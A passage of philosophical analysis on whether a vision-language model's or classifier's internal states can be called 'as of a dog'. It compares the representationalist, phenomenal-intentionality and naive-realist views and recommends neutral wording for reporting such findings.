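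In people, researchers connect functions with experience largely through reports, and even with those reports they disagree about which functions matter. A vision-language model's reports can't provide the same evidence, because the model learned from an enormous amount of text in which people describe what they see. The experiments above can therefore show how similar a model's functions are to ours, but inferring experience from those functions requires a philosophical argument.

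Whether "as of" can apply without experience depends on the theory of perception. Representationalists hold that what an experience represents determines its phenomenal character, usually together with a condition on how the system uses the state. They can allow an unconscious state to be as of a dog, because it may have the content without meeting that condition. If unit D has the right content, they can use the phrase without first settling whether the classifier is conscious.

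Phenomenal-intentionality theorists ground content in consciousness. If the classifier has no experience, then on the strong version of their view, calling unit D's state "as of" a dog is either false or a figure of speech. The moderate version might allow the phrase in a derived sense.

Naive realists, like many disjunctivists, hold that an object someone sees is part of the experience. For many naive realists, having an experience as of a dog when no dog is there means having an experience that the person could not tell apart from seeing a dog just by reflecting on it. In this sense, the phrase "as of a dog" applies only if there is a subject who could reflect in this way. A naive realist can still accept that unit D represents dogs in the scientific sense of "represents", because that claim is about a mechanism, not an experience.

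A writer who wants to stay neutral between these views could report that unit D's value for the fox was in the range typical for dogs, which commits the writer only to the measurements. "Unit D represented a dog, but the animal was a fox" also attributes content and error to the unit, which strong phenomenal-intentionality theorists would reject for a system without experience. "The unit was in a state as of a dog" adds little more if the writer explains that it is only about representation. "The model was in a state as of *seeing* a dog" is riskier because it also compares the state with a perceptual experience. A writer who says "the model had an experience as of a dog" is claiming that the model is conscious.
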